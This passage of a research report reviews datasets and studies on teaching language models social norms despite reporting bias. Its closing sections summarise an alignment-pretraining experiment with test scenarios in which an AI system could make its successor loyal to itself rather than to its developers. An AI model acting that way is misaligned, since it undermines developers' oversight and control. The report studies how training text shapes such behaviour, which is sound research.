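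They told the workers to write as if they were explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. This removes one of the main reasons for leaving things out, since a writer can't rely on a five-year-old to fill the gaps. The instruction seems to have worked. In one sentence from ROCStories, a man started asking his friends because some other people weren't sure about something. A worker responded that it's okay to ask your friends about something you need to know. Hardly anyone would write that unprompted, and a report of a violation would be unlikely to reveal it, because it permits something rather than requiring or forbidding it.

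The workers also had to avoid repeating themselves, so someone who had written that it is irresponsible to avoid your chores could not add that it is responsible to do them. That is sensible in a list of rules, but it means the number of entries about good and bad conduct does not show how many people do their chores.

For each rule, workers estimated how many people would agree with it on a five-step scale: almost nobody, 5–25%, about half, 75–90% and more than 90%. Forbes and colleagues gave "It's bad to deliberately hurt your pets" as an example of the highest step. Such estimates could help a learner distinguish a near-universal rule from a disputed one, which is hard from unprompted text because people argue most about the rules they disagree on. But they are guesses by 137 workers, 89% of whom were white and almost all of whom had lived in the United States for at least ten years. When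 50 workers rated each of 400 rules, women and people in more urban areas tended to expect slightly more agreement than others did.

None of the ratings records how often people follow a rule. Forbes and colleagues call their rules descriptive norms because the rules describe people's judgments, but in this report's terms they are injunctive norms. One option for judging an action, "Expected / OK", combines the two kinds of norm. One of its examples is showing up to work on time. People might expect this because most of their colleagues are punctual or because the boss insists on it, and the label doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

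To see whether models could learn from the collection, Forbes and colleagues trained several on 80% of the situations and had them write rules for new ones. People rated the relevance of each rule from 1 to 3. The best model, T5, averaged 2.78, compared with 1.25 for human-written rules chosen at random and 2.00 for rules copied from the most similar training situation.

The largest version of GPT-2 averaged 2.53, but the same model without pretraining averaged 1.37, barely better than random rules. The rules of thumb alone evidently weren't enough to teach a model which rule applies to a new situation. Most of that ability depended on pretraining with ordinary web text, despite that text's reporting bias.

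Researchers later merged *Social Chemistry 101* with several other collections to train a model called Delphi. One was Moral Stories, which has 12,000 seven-sentence stories by online workers, covering such things as a situation, an action and its consequence. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) object in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* that the text behind Delphi came from forums such as Reddit and may therefore contain biased examples that lead to biased judgments. Asking people to write rules about forum posts adds the missing judgments, but situations that nobody posted about are still left out.

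### Pairing bad conduct with good

Al Nahian and colleagues prefer to use the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, which has taught American children how to behave since the 1940s. Gallant always does the right thing and Goofus always does the wrong thing. For example, one panel might show Goofus pushing into a queue and the other Gallant waiting his turn.

Frazier and colleagues introduced this collection in 2019. They chose a children's comic because writers of other stories often assume readers already know the social norms.

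A learner that had only read about people pushing into queues could associate wrongdoing with queues in general. Adding separate accounts of good conduct might not correct this, but pairing does. When a second panel shows someone waiting in the same queue, only the conduct differs, so the learner can see what makes pushing in wrong.

But the proportions in a paired collection are artificial. About half of the sentences describe Goofus, so a learner that took the comic's proportions as real would conclude that children misbehave half the time. The proportions stay the same whatever the true violation rate, so a rule that 1% of people break looks the same as one that 50% break. A learner can still use the pairs to infer injunctive norms, but not descriptive ones.

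Pairing also leaves the choice of situations to the author. A children's comic will presumably cover rules that children often break. It is unlikely to cover tipping, or rules that hardly any child would think of breaking.

Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the rest. BERT correctly classified 90.8% of the test sentences as good or bad conduct, compared with 61.4% for a version that hadn't trained on the comic. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

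BERT had trained on the comic, while the researchers had told the people to consider whether each behaviour would be surprising, so the comparison doesn't show that BERT knew the norms better than the people did. Surprise is a better guide to descriptive norms than to injunctive ones. For example, few parents would be surprised by a boy who leaves his toys on the floor, even though he is behaving badly.

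The same confusion affects a second test, which used *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plot ideas for writers. Online workers labelled its plot points as "normative" or "non-normative", again after considering whether the behaviour would be surprising. The researchers kept the 555 plot points on which at least four of the five workers agreed. Without further training, the BERT model that had learned from the comic labelled 74.1% of them correctly.

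That accuracy figure makes the result look stronger than it is. The paper's other figures imply that about three-quarters of these plot points had the same label, presumably "non-normative", so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. BERT did tell the two kinds apart better than chance, and with some training on *Plotto* itself, its accuracy rose to 83.8%.

The pattern was similar on 445 events from summaries of science fiction. BERT's accuracy was 65.0% without further training and 87.4% with it, compared with about 63% for always giving the more common label. Training on the comic seems to help, but most of the improvement over guessing came from training on examples of the new kind of text.

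*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) describes using a classifier trained on the comic *Goofus & Gallant* to favour acceptable actions while a program learns another task. Like Quixote, this method rewards programs for good conduct without giving them information about how common it is.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried to label each comic panel with the principle behind it. They recruited 150 online workers to choose from a list of 27 values. The workers often disagreed because an action can uphold or violate several values at once, so the researchers switched to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked people to check its answers. They told GPT-4o whether each action followed or violated a norm, so it only had to explain the judgment. If GPT-4o had also made the judgment, the new labels could have reproduced any mistakes it had learned from its training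 text.

### Asking for what captions leave out

Image captions allow a better test of whether asking works, because the pictures show what the writers left out. Kamath and colleagues studied four things captions usually leave out: the relative positions of objects, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen next.

The researchers first checked whether models could learn to count, recognize what is absent, and judge position and time from a larger amount of ordinary text. They tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images from LAION. The versions differed in size, length of training, and whether their training data had 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion examples. Larger models with more training counted better, but at that rate they would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. They were only slightly better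 at recognizing what was absent, and no better at judging position or time.

The five model sizes scored between 26% and 31% on position, where guessing would give 25%. Adding translated captions from other languages to one model's training data raised its score on absence from 11.5% to 15.5% but lowered its other three scores. Speakers of other languages apparently leave out much the same things.

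These models differ from more successful ones in more than scale. Several models from 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored above 95% on position. Their developers haven't published the training data, so it is unclear whether they succeeded because of purpose-written captions, other training methods or something else. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that a trend across 32 models might not continue at much larger sizes.

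They then tested whether people would supply the missing information when asked. They showed workers the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three came from the existing collections COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, with minor formatting changes, and the researchers wrote the fourth. The table shows how many of the 100 captions in each group included each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
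|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (general description) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for position and number) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (asks for position and number) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Because the photographs were the same, the differences must come from the instructions or from chance differences between the workers. The increases for absence and time are too large to plausibly be due to chance. People could evidently see and describe these things, but did not think them worth mentioning until asked.

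The comparison involving COCO captions is less fair than it looks, because the COCO instructions told people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The captions therefore don't show what people would do without guidance. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo groups hardly mentioned time either.

Asking for longer captions did not bring out all the missing information. When Kamath and colleagues used the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words for 50 of the photographs, the shares of captions mentioning position and number roughly doubled, but no captions mentioned absence or time. Asking for one kind of information also did not reliably produce another. To collect accounts of ordinary conduct in this way, a developer would have to know in advance which ordinary acts people leave out.

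There is less evidence that such captions improve models. Kamath and colleagues took a version of LLaVA-1.5 that scored 49.8% on counting and trained it on about 26,000 more examples. When 39% of these involved counting, the same share that their own instructions had produced, the score rose to 54.4%. With the same number of examples from LLaVA's usual training data, it rose only to 50.7%. The counting examples helped, but they came from an existing set of counting questions, not from captions written for this purpose. The model still scored far below humans, who scored 100%. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to create a large collection with their instructions and train a model on it from the start.

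Even a collection of that kind would not necessarily have the right frequencies. More than half of the captions mentioned something absent because the researchers had asked for it, and a photograph has no true number of absences for the captions to match. Non-payment does have a true rate, because each diner either paid or didn't. If a review website asked every reviewer whether they had paid, and they answered honestly, its reviews would give the correct rate of non-payment among reviewers. The rate among all diners might still be lower, because people who had quarrelled over the bill would be more likely to write a review.

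Having a language model write the missing accounts would be cheaper, but it risks introducing errors like those in LLaVA-1.5's training data. GPT-4 wrote much of that text, with instructions to include the number and position of objects. Words for numbers appeared in 12.4% of the text, but after checking a sample, Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 6.0% contained real counting. Many of the errors were false descriptions, such as placing an object on the left when it was on the right. A model that wrote thousands of accounts of restaurant meals could similarly misrepresent how often diners leave without paying, and nobody could check its accounts against a picture.

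### Changing the balance of good and bad conduct in training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text with different amounts of good and bad conduct by AI systems, not people. They wanted to know whether stories and articles about dangerous AI lead a language model to behave the same way when told that it is an AI assistant.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Other language models generated these documents in forms such as news articles, research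 papers and stories.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

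| Training text | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The last two models were trained on the same amount of extra text, so the difference between them probably comes from the text's content. Adding good examples was much more effective than removing discussion of AI. The effect of good examples, unlike that of bad ones, spread to scenarios that the documents didn't cover.

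This is the best evidence here that a small change in the balance of training text can change how a model behaves, but it isn't evidence that accounts of ordinary conduct would have the same effect. The good examples were about high-stakes decisions, and in many of them the AI system considered the bad option and explained why it rejected it. They are more like Gallant's panels than a report that someone queued and paid. The models also differed little on tests of general personality traits such as openness and extraversion, so the effect may have been fairly narrow.

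The experiment also didn't correct a reporting bias, since Tice and colleagues didn't try to match the documents to how AI systems really behave. They wanted the models to choose the bad option as rarely as possible, so they had no reason to worry about overstating how often AI systems behave well. Someone trying to teach a descriptive norm would have to avoid overstating how common the good behavior is. A model trained on so many accounts of paid meals that it predicted everyone pays would be wrong about the restaurant chain, even if it behaved well in a restaurant itself.

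The differences shrank but did not disappear after the later stages of training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra accounts of bad conduct now did better than the ordinary model too. Tice and colleagues suggest that models that have seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, removing reports of violations could sometimes make a model harder to correct.

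The good examples helped even when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. The finished model then chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added the examples throughout. A developer could therefore try this kind of correction without training a new model from scratch.

All of these models were small by current standards. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over a long task. The models with good examples scored an average of two to four percentage points lower on general tests of ability.

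Stories were much less effective than the original set of documents. One version added thousands of public-domain stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Another added nearly 29,000 new stories about a character with good principles. Tice and colleagues suggest that much of a long story is plot and scenery, whereas many of the original documents stated directly how an AI system behaves and why. The original documents were also more like the test scenarios, which could explain the whole difference.

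If directness was part of the reason, a model might learn more from a few plain statements that most diners pay than from thousands of stories in which characters happen to pay. That would fit Liu and colleagues' results on colour, since large models may have learned from similar general statements that most bananas are yellow.
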